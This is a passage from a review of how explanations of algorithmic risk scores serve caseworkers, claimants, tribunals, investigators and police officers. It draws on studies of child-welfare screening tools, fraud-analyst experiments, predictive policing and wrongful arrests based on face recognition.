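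Kolářová and Schmude warn that a justification without factual evidence can satisfy its reader even while the system discriminates. They also insist that institutions must be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate. They use cookie notices as a cautionary example, because these give people a responsibility without a simple way to exercise it, so people stop paying attention and sign away their rights. Their proposals, like those for decision-makers, have not yet been properly tested.

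One reason not to rely on the claimant to find an error is that he reads his explanation too late, in the letter that tells him the money has stopped. Even a successful appeal may come after the rent was due. The caseworker has a weaker motive to look for the error, but she reads her explanation before she signs, so only she can prevent the harm. That is a good reason to give her an explanation of her own, as long as it doesn't replace his.

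### One record, several presentations

Two explanations can conflict, or can each be accurate and still mislead. If the caseworker's screen lists both the deposits and the second adult, but the letter gives only the counterfactual about the address, the claimant may collect proof that his brother moved out and arrive at the hearing with no evidence about the deposits.

A single explanation for everybody would avoid this, since everyone would argue over the same text. The law often uses one. Sovrano and colleagues point out that legal explanations may address an "average" patient or customer rather than each individual. But a text that suits the average claimant may leave out the warnings that would make a caseworker hesitate, and adding everything the caseworker and an auditor need would make it hard for the claimant to find the two sentences he can act on.

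A better answer starts from a distinction that Sovrano and colleagues draw between methods that extract information from a model and methods that arrange it for a reader. The office could extract the information once, keep it as a single record, and present it differently to each person. For the invented claim, the result might look like this:

| In the record | To the caseworker, before she signs | To the claimant, in the letter | To the tribunal |
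|---|---|---|---|
| Second adult at the address, medium effect | "Nobody has confirmed this entry since January. Check it first." | "Our records show another adult in your home. If this is wrong, send us proof." | The entry, its date, and the score without it |
| Two cash deposits in May, large effect | "The model cannot tell wages from gifts or repaid loans." | "You received two cash deposits in May. Please tell us what they were." | The bank records and the claimant's reply |
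| Score of 0.82, roughly a 26 per cent chance of fraud | "About three in four claims with this score involve no fraud." | "A computer program selected your claim. About three in four claims with this score involve no fraud." | The data and method behind the estimate |

The versions can leave out details and change the wording, but none may contradict the record or name a cause that is not in it. This deals with conflicting accounts, but the office could still leave out whatever embarrasses it. The temptation would be greatest with the last row, since an office might tell its caseworkers that most of these suspicions are wrong and see no need to tell the claimants. The claimant and the tribunal therefore need access to the record to compare it with the version they received. Trade secrets may limit what the claimant sees, but they do not justify giving him a different account.

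### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, would consider most of this irrelevant to consumers. The paper deals with credit scoring in the European Union and borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the "context of discovery", which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the "context of justification", which is the reasons they can give for it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity that led to the ruling. A judge who consults an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that consults a credit score should meet the same standard.

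On this view, technical explanations meet the needs of the developers who invented them. If a bank tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal, the applicant is no better able to protect their interests. Górski calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction". The paper also cites earlier research, some of it Górski's own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of explanation tools.

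For the caseworker's letter, this is largely right. No attribution chart will say why the claimant's account of the money did not persuade her.

The comparison with judges has a weakness, though. Górski draws on legal realism, which stresses how far a judge's published reasons may differ from what actually moved the judge. In court, public hearings and appeals limit the harm this can do, but a lender's model may process thousands of applications without a hearing. Suppose the model marks applicants down for a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity. The lender could still find a respectable reason for each refusal, such as a short employment history or high debt, and every refusal letter would look sound. To detect the pattern, someone has to know what the model did. For this reason Kolářová and Schmude, who also want justifications, accept that justifications must come with factual explanations.

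Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with expert rules to guard against invented facts. The letters would be cheaper to produce and probably more readable. But a plausible justification would also be easy to produce for any score, including a wrong one, and a caseworker may sign the letter without having weighed the reasons in it.

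The caseworker therefore needs an explanation mainly to check her justification. If her case is weak without the score of 0.82, she has to know what produced the score, because it may be based on the same two deposits she has already counted.

### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, raise a different objection, that explanations could draw blame away from the humans who deserve it. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that we blame others in response to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons after each decision seems able to act for bad reasons. It may also seem more capable and more intentional than a system that gives none, and people tend to blame agents with those qualities. They may then overlook the developers' responsibility.

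Affected people may also be blamed. A counterfactual explanation can suggest to the claimant that he controlled the result. Lima and colleagues fear that developers could exploit both impressions to make a scapegoat of the machine or the affected person. They prefer models that people can understand from the start over explanations added afterwards, and they want binding regulation of developers. They say little about people like the caseworker, except that users may bear the developers' responsibility because users are closest to the harm.

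Three members of the same team, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a junior software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. In different versions, the system gave no reason, cited Taylor's lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, from 0 to 6.

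The ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the developer, the company or the system. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose system had wrongly classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. How much they blamed the hospital depended more on whether she died than on the system's explanation.

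These results count against the prediction that blame will shift to systems that explain themselves, at least for one-sentence explanations. Each group in the first study had about 70 people, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but too few for a small one. A more serious limitation is that the "user" was always an organisation. No employee reviewed the output or signed anything, so the studies don't show whether people would blame a caseworker more or less if she had read an explanation. An older experiment that the paper cites adds to the uncertainty, because it found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

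*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the person who must answer for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspapers reported "human error". Better information might well have prevented the operators' mistake.

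A better explanation might not have saved Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The wings then met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. In Elish's judgement, the pilots had enough information to react, but the system had in many ways disempowered them. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and years of automated flight had left the two junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

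Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits and news reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish thinks it mattered that investigators had months to find the cause before the story broke, and that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

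Three accidents chosen to illustrate an idea cannot establish how often this happens, but the contrast suggests, uncomfortably, that a clear explanation may make the person who receives it easier to blame. A caseworker who has received a clear explanation tailored to her job can no longer say that she didn't know, as the technicians who had been told nothing reasonably could.

### Control, or a record of whom to blame

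A tailored explanation can protect the caseworker or expose her, depending on what she can do after reading it. Two of the branch managers in *From Tool to Agent* described applicants whose bankruptcies followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers believed the software had misjudged these people, but it gave them little way to record the circumstances or change the result. A better explanation would have helped them deliver the refusal more gracefully. *From Tool to Agent* calls this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the AI system.

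Formal authority may not be enough either. The recruiting director in the same study could reject the software's recommendation but had to explain any disagreement to the team. Once the recommendation had appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Two caseworkers in different benefits offices might read the same explanation, that nobody has confirmed the address entry and that three in four claims with this score involve no fraud. The explanation helps the first caseworker control the decision, because she has half an hour for the file, may telephone the claimant, and must write down her reasons whether or not she suspends payment. The second has four minutes and must send her manager a memo whenever she goes against the score. She will probably suspend payment, and the main effect of the explanation will be a log entry showing that she saw the warning.

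The second office could produce that entry at the tribunal as proof of human oversight. The explanation on her screen would be faithful, clear and suited to her role, but it would make her easier to blame without giving her more freedom to decide. A fairer record would also cover the people above her. If it shows that she saw the warning about the address, it should also show that she had four minutes for the file, that her manager chose the cut-off of 0.70, and what the developers had told the office about the model's errors.

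## What do caseworkers need from an explanation?

Caseworkers have only minutes for some files. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched two supervisors at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. Each decision was whether the county should investigate a family. The file contained the caller's allegation, information from the family's records, the call screener's recommendation, and a risk score between 1 and 20.

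A supervisor who closes the file may leave a child with a violent parent, and one who orders an investigation may put a family through it needlessly. Benefits caseworkers face a similar choice. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) links wrongful accusations by fraud-detection systems to bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma.

Much of the research on how caseworkers use scores comes from child protection, partly because Allegheny County gave researchers access. Twenty-six American states had at least considered predictive analytics for child welfare by 2021, according to a civil liberties survey that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites.

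### One number on a bar

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the early version. One model estimated the probability that a child would be placed in care outside the home, and another estimated the probability of a further call about the child. The software converted both into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the call screener the highest score for any child in the case. It did not show the inputs or give reasons for the score.

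A placement score of 18 or more was labelled "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still decide against an investigation. The screener was the operator, and the supervisor was the accountable decision-maker, who received the same unexplained score along with the screener's recommendation.

Staff often overrode the label. In the first 17 months they investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, excluding calls that the law required them to investigate. But they did not ignore the tool, since the share they investigated among cases that belonged in the mandatory band rose from 58 per cent before its introduction to 71 per cent after, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether human oversight is real by how often reviewers reject a system's recommendations, and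 Allegheny's oversight was real by that standard.

### Did the overrides correct errors?

A software fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. This later allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare the scores that screeners had seen with scores they recalculated.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had simply followed the number, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was right. The visits that followed suggest that staff chose well. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

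Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly applied the mandatory label, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time.

The recalculated score is only an estimate of a child's risk, and it draws largely on the same county records that the screeners could open. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the screeners read those records and noticed history that the software had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

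They also suggest that an explanation listing the input values might have exposed the fault, since a screener who had just read about three earlier investigations would notice a line that reads "previous investigations: 0". But screeners might equally have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and accepted wrong recommendations, which is called overreliance. Nobody tested either possibility in Allegheny.

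Overrides also affected racial disparities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of research by Hao-Fei Cheng and others, reports that staff reduced the disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker discounted old criminal records, reasoning that a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on a family's present situation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found only slight changes in the rates for Black and white children, but they compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while Cheng's team compared the staff's decisions with the tool's recommendations.

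### What the screeners said was missing

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and found that four things affected how much they relied on the tool's score: what they knew about the family that the model did not, what they believed the tool was good at, pressure from the organisation, and the mismatch between the tool's prediction and their own task. By then, the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, whereas a screener has to decide whether the current allegation justifies a visit.

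After five years, many of these workers considered the tool a missed opportunity. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents the same tool as an example of human-centred design and partly credits the agency's leaders. Both accounts may be accurate, since leaders can be closely involved in designing a tool while the workers who take the calls learn little about it.

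In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues presented ten ideas for a better interface to 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors. The staff felt they had received little training or information about how the model worked. They liked ideas that would help them understand the score, control the tool or give feedback on it, and they also wanted a way to bring in what they knew about a family's circumstances. These requests went beyond an earlier dashboard by Zytek and colleagues, which explained to social workers how a model arrived at its predictions.

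The caseworkers were uneasy about two ideas that researchers often recommend. One showed what had happened in similar past cases, which software found by comparing the model's inputs. The other warned that a case was unusual because few past cases resembled it. The workers were also uncomfortable with the underlying assumption that other families' histories are a sound basis for judging this one. A supervisor who has to defend a decision would have some reason to share that discomfort, because it would be awkward to cite "seven of the ten most similar families" to a parent who asks what she did wrong.

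Language models can read case notes, which the Allegheny tool could not, but reading them does not supply all the missing context. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used Llama 3.1 on the notes of a Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress towards agreed goals. The system could flag progress and departures from the plan, but it missed developments that required a social worker's judgement to recognise, and these were where staff most wanted help. A current model would probably read the notes better than Llama 3.1, which is now old, but it would still lack any information that nobody recorded.

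The Allegheny tool was still under scrutiny in March 2026, when Stewart's table of cases listed a US Justice Department investigation of the county as ongoing. The table also records that Oregon discontinued its own child-welfare tool in 2022. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* treats Allegheny as a test of whether continuous outside audits can stop such a tool drifting from support towards control.

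### A trial in which nobody explained the score

The strongest evidence that a risk score can help comes from a county that did not explain individual scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

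Children in those households had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The reduction in harm did not come from investigating more families or more of the children with high scores.

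Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that the score saved effort. The model summarised a family's past contact with the authorities and did not use the new allegation. Judging by their notes, the teams paid more attention to things the model left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed, once the history was condensed into a number. The gains were concentrated in the more complex reports.

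The teams did have a general explanation of the model. They knew what it predicted and what information it used, nearly all of which they could look up themselves. Before the trial, they had also worked through examples in which the score would mislead them. A child with no history would get a low score, but the law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history would probably get a high score even if the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

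The Colorado trial's findings on race differ from those in Allegheny, where staff corrected the tool. The tool seems to have corrected decisions by Colorado staff, who investigated low-scoring Black children less often when they could see the score, with no detectable rise in harm. This finding is tentative, however, because Black children made up only about 4 per cent of the sample.

Transcripts from another Colorado county suggest a smaller effect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines recordings of teams in Douglas County discussing 207 reports, some with a score and some without, soon after a similar tool was introduced. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. They changed a decision because of a high score only twice. When a team disagreed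 with the score, caseworkers said it relied too heavily on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a score can change what a team discusses without anyone saying they changed their mind. Transcripts would show a change of mind only if someone stated it. But the two counties also differed, and the Douglas County teams were still getting used to their tool.

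Neither study tested whether caseworkers need explanations of individual scores, because no team received any. The decision whether to investigate a family was also unusually private. Families whom the Colorado teams chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, and an investigator still had to visit the others before anything else happened. A score alone may be enough for choosing which families to investigate, but it may not be enough for a caseworker who stops a claimant's money and has to send a letter explaining why.

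### The counselor across the desk

That letter may soon reach a social counselor, whose job is to help clients deal with welfare agencies. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface to help counselors understand and challenge the output of a welfare-fraud detection system. In the Vienna project's three stages, the researchers analysed what counselors needed to know, turned those needs into requirements, and designed and evaluated interfaces, first in rough form and then in detail.

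Counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They wanted short, clear explanations that took into account how the information might affect a client emotionally. Explanations could help counselors find possible grounds for a challenge and talk to the client, and a conversational format let them ask their own questions. A person still needed to intervene, because a challenge involves the counselor, the client and the agency.

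A design study like this can show what counselors want and whether they can use it, but it can't show that an agency would reverse more of its wrong decisions. Helping counselors might still help claimants who are unlikely to appeal alone. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports that fear and a lack of legal knowledge kept people from contesting decisions about public services, and that those who did contest them relied on intermediaries who accompanied them through the process.

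The caseworker will have to answer the counselor's questions, even though the counselor isn't accountable for the decision. In the hypothetical benefits case, a counselor who could remove the second adult from the inputs would see that the score fell below 0.70 and would ask the claimant where his brother lives. The caseworker should be able to run the same test before she signs.

### A readable model and an unreadable refusal

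Canada's visitor-visa system shows how an institution can meet its own standards of explanation and still leave applicants guessing. The immigration department uses a model to sort applications from abroad by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official assessments of the model with what applicants write on Reddit.

The system does well on paper. It uses a decision tree, one of the most readable kinds of model. Reviewers at the National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree, partly because it is readable. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". The department's impact assessment describes audit trails and bias testing, and rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The system can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer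 can refuse a visa.

A Reddit user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours. The friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay and had more for the rest of the journey. He was refused on the grounds that his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel." The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others with similar letters compared bank balances and advised one another to prove that they owned property or had approved leave from work.

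People who post about visas on Reddit are not typical applicants, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as such. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts they collected fell into the groups of discussions about visitor visas specifically. The department could also reply that the model's clarity has nothing to do with the refusals, because officers write them.

That reply is correct. The department can explain how it sorted the application, but the applicant needs to know why it was refused. The officer can't connect the two, because the department deliberately withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from officers. It does this with good reason, since officers can't defer to a rating they haven't seen, but it also keeps them from noticing when the sorting goes wrong.

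Vague reasons may also create more work for the department. Das and colleagues warn that applicants who guess at the criteria and try to match them may misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify and delays later applicants.

### What should be on the caseworker's screen

A caseworker first needs to know the source of each important input. From "Second adult at address: medium effect," she can see what moved the score but not where to check it. The explanation should also give the source and date, as in "Second adult at address, from the municipal register, last confirmed in January," and link to the register entry. Allegheny's screeners caught errors because they could see the information behind the score. An explanation that only repeats the value the model used would repeat the model's mistake, and a tidy summary might discourage her from looking further.

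The caseworker also needs to know what the model leaves out. Some omissions are the same in every case and belong in training, as in the Colorado trial. For example, the fraud model cannot distinguish wages from a repaid loan. Other omissions depend on the file. If the claimant uploaded a letter on 3 June and the model uses only database fields, the screen can show that the score does not account for the letter. This requires no explanation method because it is a simple fact about the software.

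How often the model errs on such cases is harder to convey. The screen in the Colorado trial gave the probability of removal in a corner: 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The teams seem to have talked only about the score. A caseworker who hears "20 out of 20" may not realise that about half of such children stay at home. (Removal is also the agency's own decision, so even that figure does not measure how many children are in danger.)

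An overall error rate may be too general to help the caseworker, and Allegheny's workers disliked comparisons with similar families. It might be better to report errors by type of evidence, for example, "Of the last 40 claims flagged mainly because of a register entry, 18 had no second adult." This statistic is still about other people, but it describes how reliable the register is and casts no suspicion on the claimant. To produce it, the office would have to record what its caseworkers found, including when they found nothing. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing AI in public benefits, recommends similar structured feedback.

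Finally, the caseworker needs wording she can put in the file or the letter. The Canadian refusal gives only a category, finances. A usable sentence gives the fact, its source and the evidence that would rebut it: "The municipal register shows a second adult at your address. If he has moved out, please send us his new tenancy agreement or another document with his new address." The software can draft this from the record, but the caseworker should write her own reasons for suspending payment.

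A caseworker with six minutes for a file may read only two lines of an explanation, so the entry most worth checking should come first, even if another input affected the score more. The deposits contributed more to the 0.82, but she could settle the register entry the same morning with a phone call about the brother. Designers working on their own are unlikely to get that order right. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Hutchinson, 2025) describes a more promising method, in which staff helped design an interface, used it with live client data in their meetings, and brought those experiences to the next design session.

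## What do investigators and police officers need from an explanation?

A caseworker who doubts a register entry can phone the claimant and ask who lives with him. If she suspects fraud and passes the claim to an investigator, the investigator may not be able to ask, because a claimant who learned of the inquiry could coach his brother or throw away his payslips. The claimant therefore cannot correct the record yet, and he may never learn that a model flagged him if the investigator drops the case.

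The investigator also uses the score of 0.82 differently, to decide where to look and not yet to decide anything about the claimant's money. Leads can be worth following even if three out of four are wrong, as long as he checks each one before acting on it. But if the case reaches court, a defence lawyer may go through his file and ask why he suspected the claimant. An explanation therefore has to help him search and help other people retrace his search later.

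### Two experiments with the same three analysts

The best evidence on whether explanations help with the search comes from an online retailer. Its model scores each payment for fraud. Software approves payments with low scores and refuses those with high scores, and human analysts review those in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional analysts on 1,300 real transactions from this uncertain band, sampled so that half were fraudulent. For 200 transactions the analysts saw only the data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. For another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900 they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six most influential inputs, in red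 if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time with the data alone, but only 51 per cent of the time with the score, which is close to chance. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent, but this improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Even the drop from 62 to 51 per cent is uncertain (p = 0.08), and it counts as significant only because the researchers used a 10 per cent threshold instead of the usual 5. The score clearly made the analysts faster, cutting the average review from about 60 seconds to 45.

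In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same three analysts on new transactions, 500 for each condition. This time 15 per cent were fraudulent, the real rate in the uncertain band. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One listed inputs chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

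The team also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost, which it called percent dollar regret. It estimated that blocking a genuine order costs the retailer 0.8 times the order's value, because the customer may not try another card and may not come back. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. A genuine order that goes through is worth four times its value, including the customer's future purchases. Regret is the money lost through mistakes divided by the money the retailer would have made with none:

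regret = (0.8 × genuine orders blocked + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × all genuine orders), with every order counted at its dollar value.

If a retailer receives nine genuine orders and one fraudulent order, each for $100, a perfect analyst would earn it $3,600. Approving the fraudulent order or blocking one genuine order would each give an accuracy of 90 per cent, but the first mistake loses $300, a regret of 8.3 per cent, and the second loses $80, a regret of 2.2 per cent.

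| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
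| With random inputs | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy but hardly changed regret. The analysts blocked fewer genuine orders but caught about the same share of the fraud, which accounts for most of the money lost. Explanations did not measurably improve on the score alone, and they made the analysts slower. The real explanations did no better than the random ones, but they made the analysts more confident. With LIME, the analysts said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. Regret was also highest with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance.

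The different fraud rates probably explain much of why the score hurt accuracy in one experiment and helped in the other. In 2022 the analysts approved 72 per cent of orders without the score and 81 per cent with it. Extra approvals are usually correct when 15 per cent of orders are fraudulent, but half of them are likely to be mistakes when half the orders are fraudulent. The fraud rates can't explain the whole difference, because in 2021 the analysts also blocked a slightly larger share of genuine orders once they saw the score. Accuracy is also a poor guide at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved every order would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions.

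The two experiments disagree less about explanations than the second paper suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant gain over the score alone in their own tests. Neither experiment showed that attributions helped these analysts make better decisions.

For police work, the figures on escalation may matter more. The times for 2022 include a ten-minute penalty for every order an analyst escalated. The score cut escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. A retailer welcomes that saving, but in a criminal inquiry a second person often needs to look more closely at a lead, and a score that makes investigators feel they can skip that step could do harm.

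Both experiments have limits. They included only three analysts, although these were the retailer's whole team. The analysts always worked with the data alone first and the explanations last, so practice may have made them faster in the later stages. They also did not have to justify a blocked order to the customer or to a court. In interviews after the second experiment, they asked for explanations they could check against the rest of the data and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been, neither of which an attribution list provides.

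### More trust, but no better decisions

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations on 12 officers who had retired from the Dutch police within the past five years. They recruited retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part. In each of eight rounds, an officer read investigation notes, chose a place on a map to send a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. Some officers saw no explanation, while others saw one in text, pictures or both. The text version gave a confidence score, the main factors with percentages and a similar past case.

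Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust in the assistant (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the others), but their decisions were no better. The researchers also measured *appropriate* trust, for instance whether people followed the assistant when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong, and no format improved it. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds. They would have done equally well by always following the assistant, and slightly better by always following the notes.

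The study had 12 officers in four groups, so the difference in trust may be due to who happened to be in each group. The researchers also decided in advance which place was "correct", because nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good. A second study, with 180 members of the public, was large enough for statistical tests and found no effect on appropriate trust or reported trust. Twelve of these participants said they simply accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

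Half of the retired officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves first and then looked at the recommendation. That habit protects against overreliance, but it can also lead officers to use the system for reassurance. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement and rarely changed their minds when a recommendation did not, even with an explanation. An investigator who already suspects the claimant will probably welcome a list that puts "cash deposits" at the top. An explanation for investigators should therefore prominently show whatever counts against the lead.

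### Reasons in police terms

Police staff ask for plainer explanations than most explanation tools provide. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a program that classifies text. These employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it made the model understandable. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, a 2025 review from Europol's Innovation Lab, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues draw on that study to recommend using natural language, few words and only one numerical measure, and testing how officers interpret the result. They also cite its worrying finding that some people misread an explanation so badly that their decision contradicted both the model's output and the explanation.

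*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 criminal investigators at a British agency. The investigators wanted each output to come with a short report listing the main elements they could go back and review. They also liked the idea of a confidence score, and one wanted the tool to flag uncertain results. According to the interviewers' notes, another said they could not hand over the tool's output "without being certain". That investigator would operate the tool, and the colleague who received the output might have to defend it.

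Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia use a model called SKALA to predict each week which residential areas face a higher risk of burglary. Regional analysts evaluate and forward the predictions, which patrol officers eventually act on. In the field study *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (2025), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues let four of these analysts question the predictions through a chat-like tool. The analysts found the statistical inputs hard to understand, and some struggled with counterfactuals even when the wording was clear. One wanted to know why the model had *not* marked a certain area.

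Another analyst described an ideal explanation: burglars ignore an area because the people there have little money and "can't afford watches". Any officer would understand that. But the inputs behind the explanations were mainly counts and timings of past offences, so a story about watches would have been plausible and unfaithful. A better translation would keep the model's facts and change only the words, for example "Four burglaries within 400 metres in the past ten days". (The researchers had no access to SKALA's real model either. They trained a substitute on its past outputs, and in some regions the substitute found only a quarter of the risk areas, so even the tool's own explanations may have misdescribed SKALA.)

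The tool also showed analysts how uncertain the basis for a prediction was, so they had to decide what to do about that uncertainty. Previously they had received a finished prediction, and only the SKALA team saw the uncertainty behind it. An analyst who keeps these doubts to herself leaves the patrol officer with more confidence than the evidence supports. When an inquiry may end in an arrest, analysts should pass on their doubts along with the lead.

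### When a face match becomes an arrest

The most visible failures here have involved face recognition. The software converts a face in a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces in a database, and returns the people who look most similar. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years linked to the technology. That count cannot give an error rate, because it includes only the mistakes that came to light and nobody has compared it with the number of searches.

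In August 2024 a man tried to cash a forged cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran an image of the man through face recognition software, and police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and found that the detective did not have immunity from the suit at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Courts generally take the plaintiff's allegations as true this early in a case, so the ruling does not establish what the detective did or failed to do.

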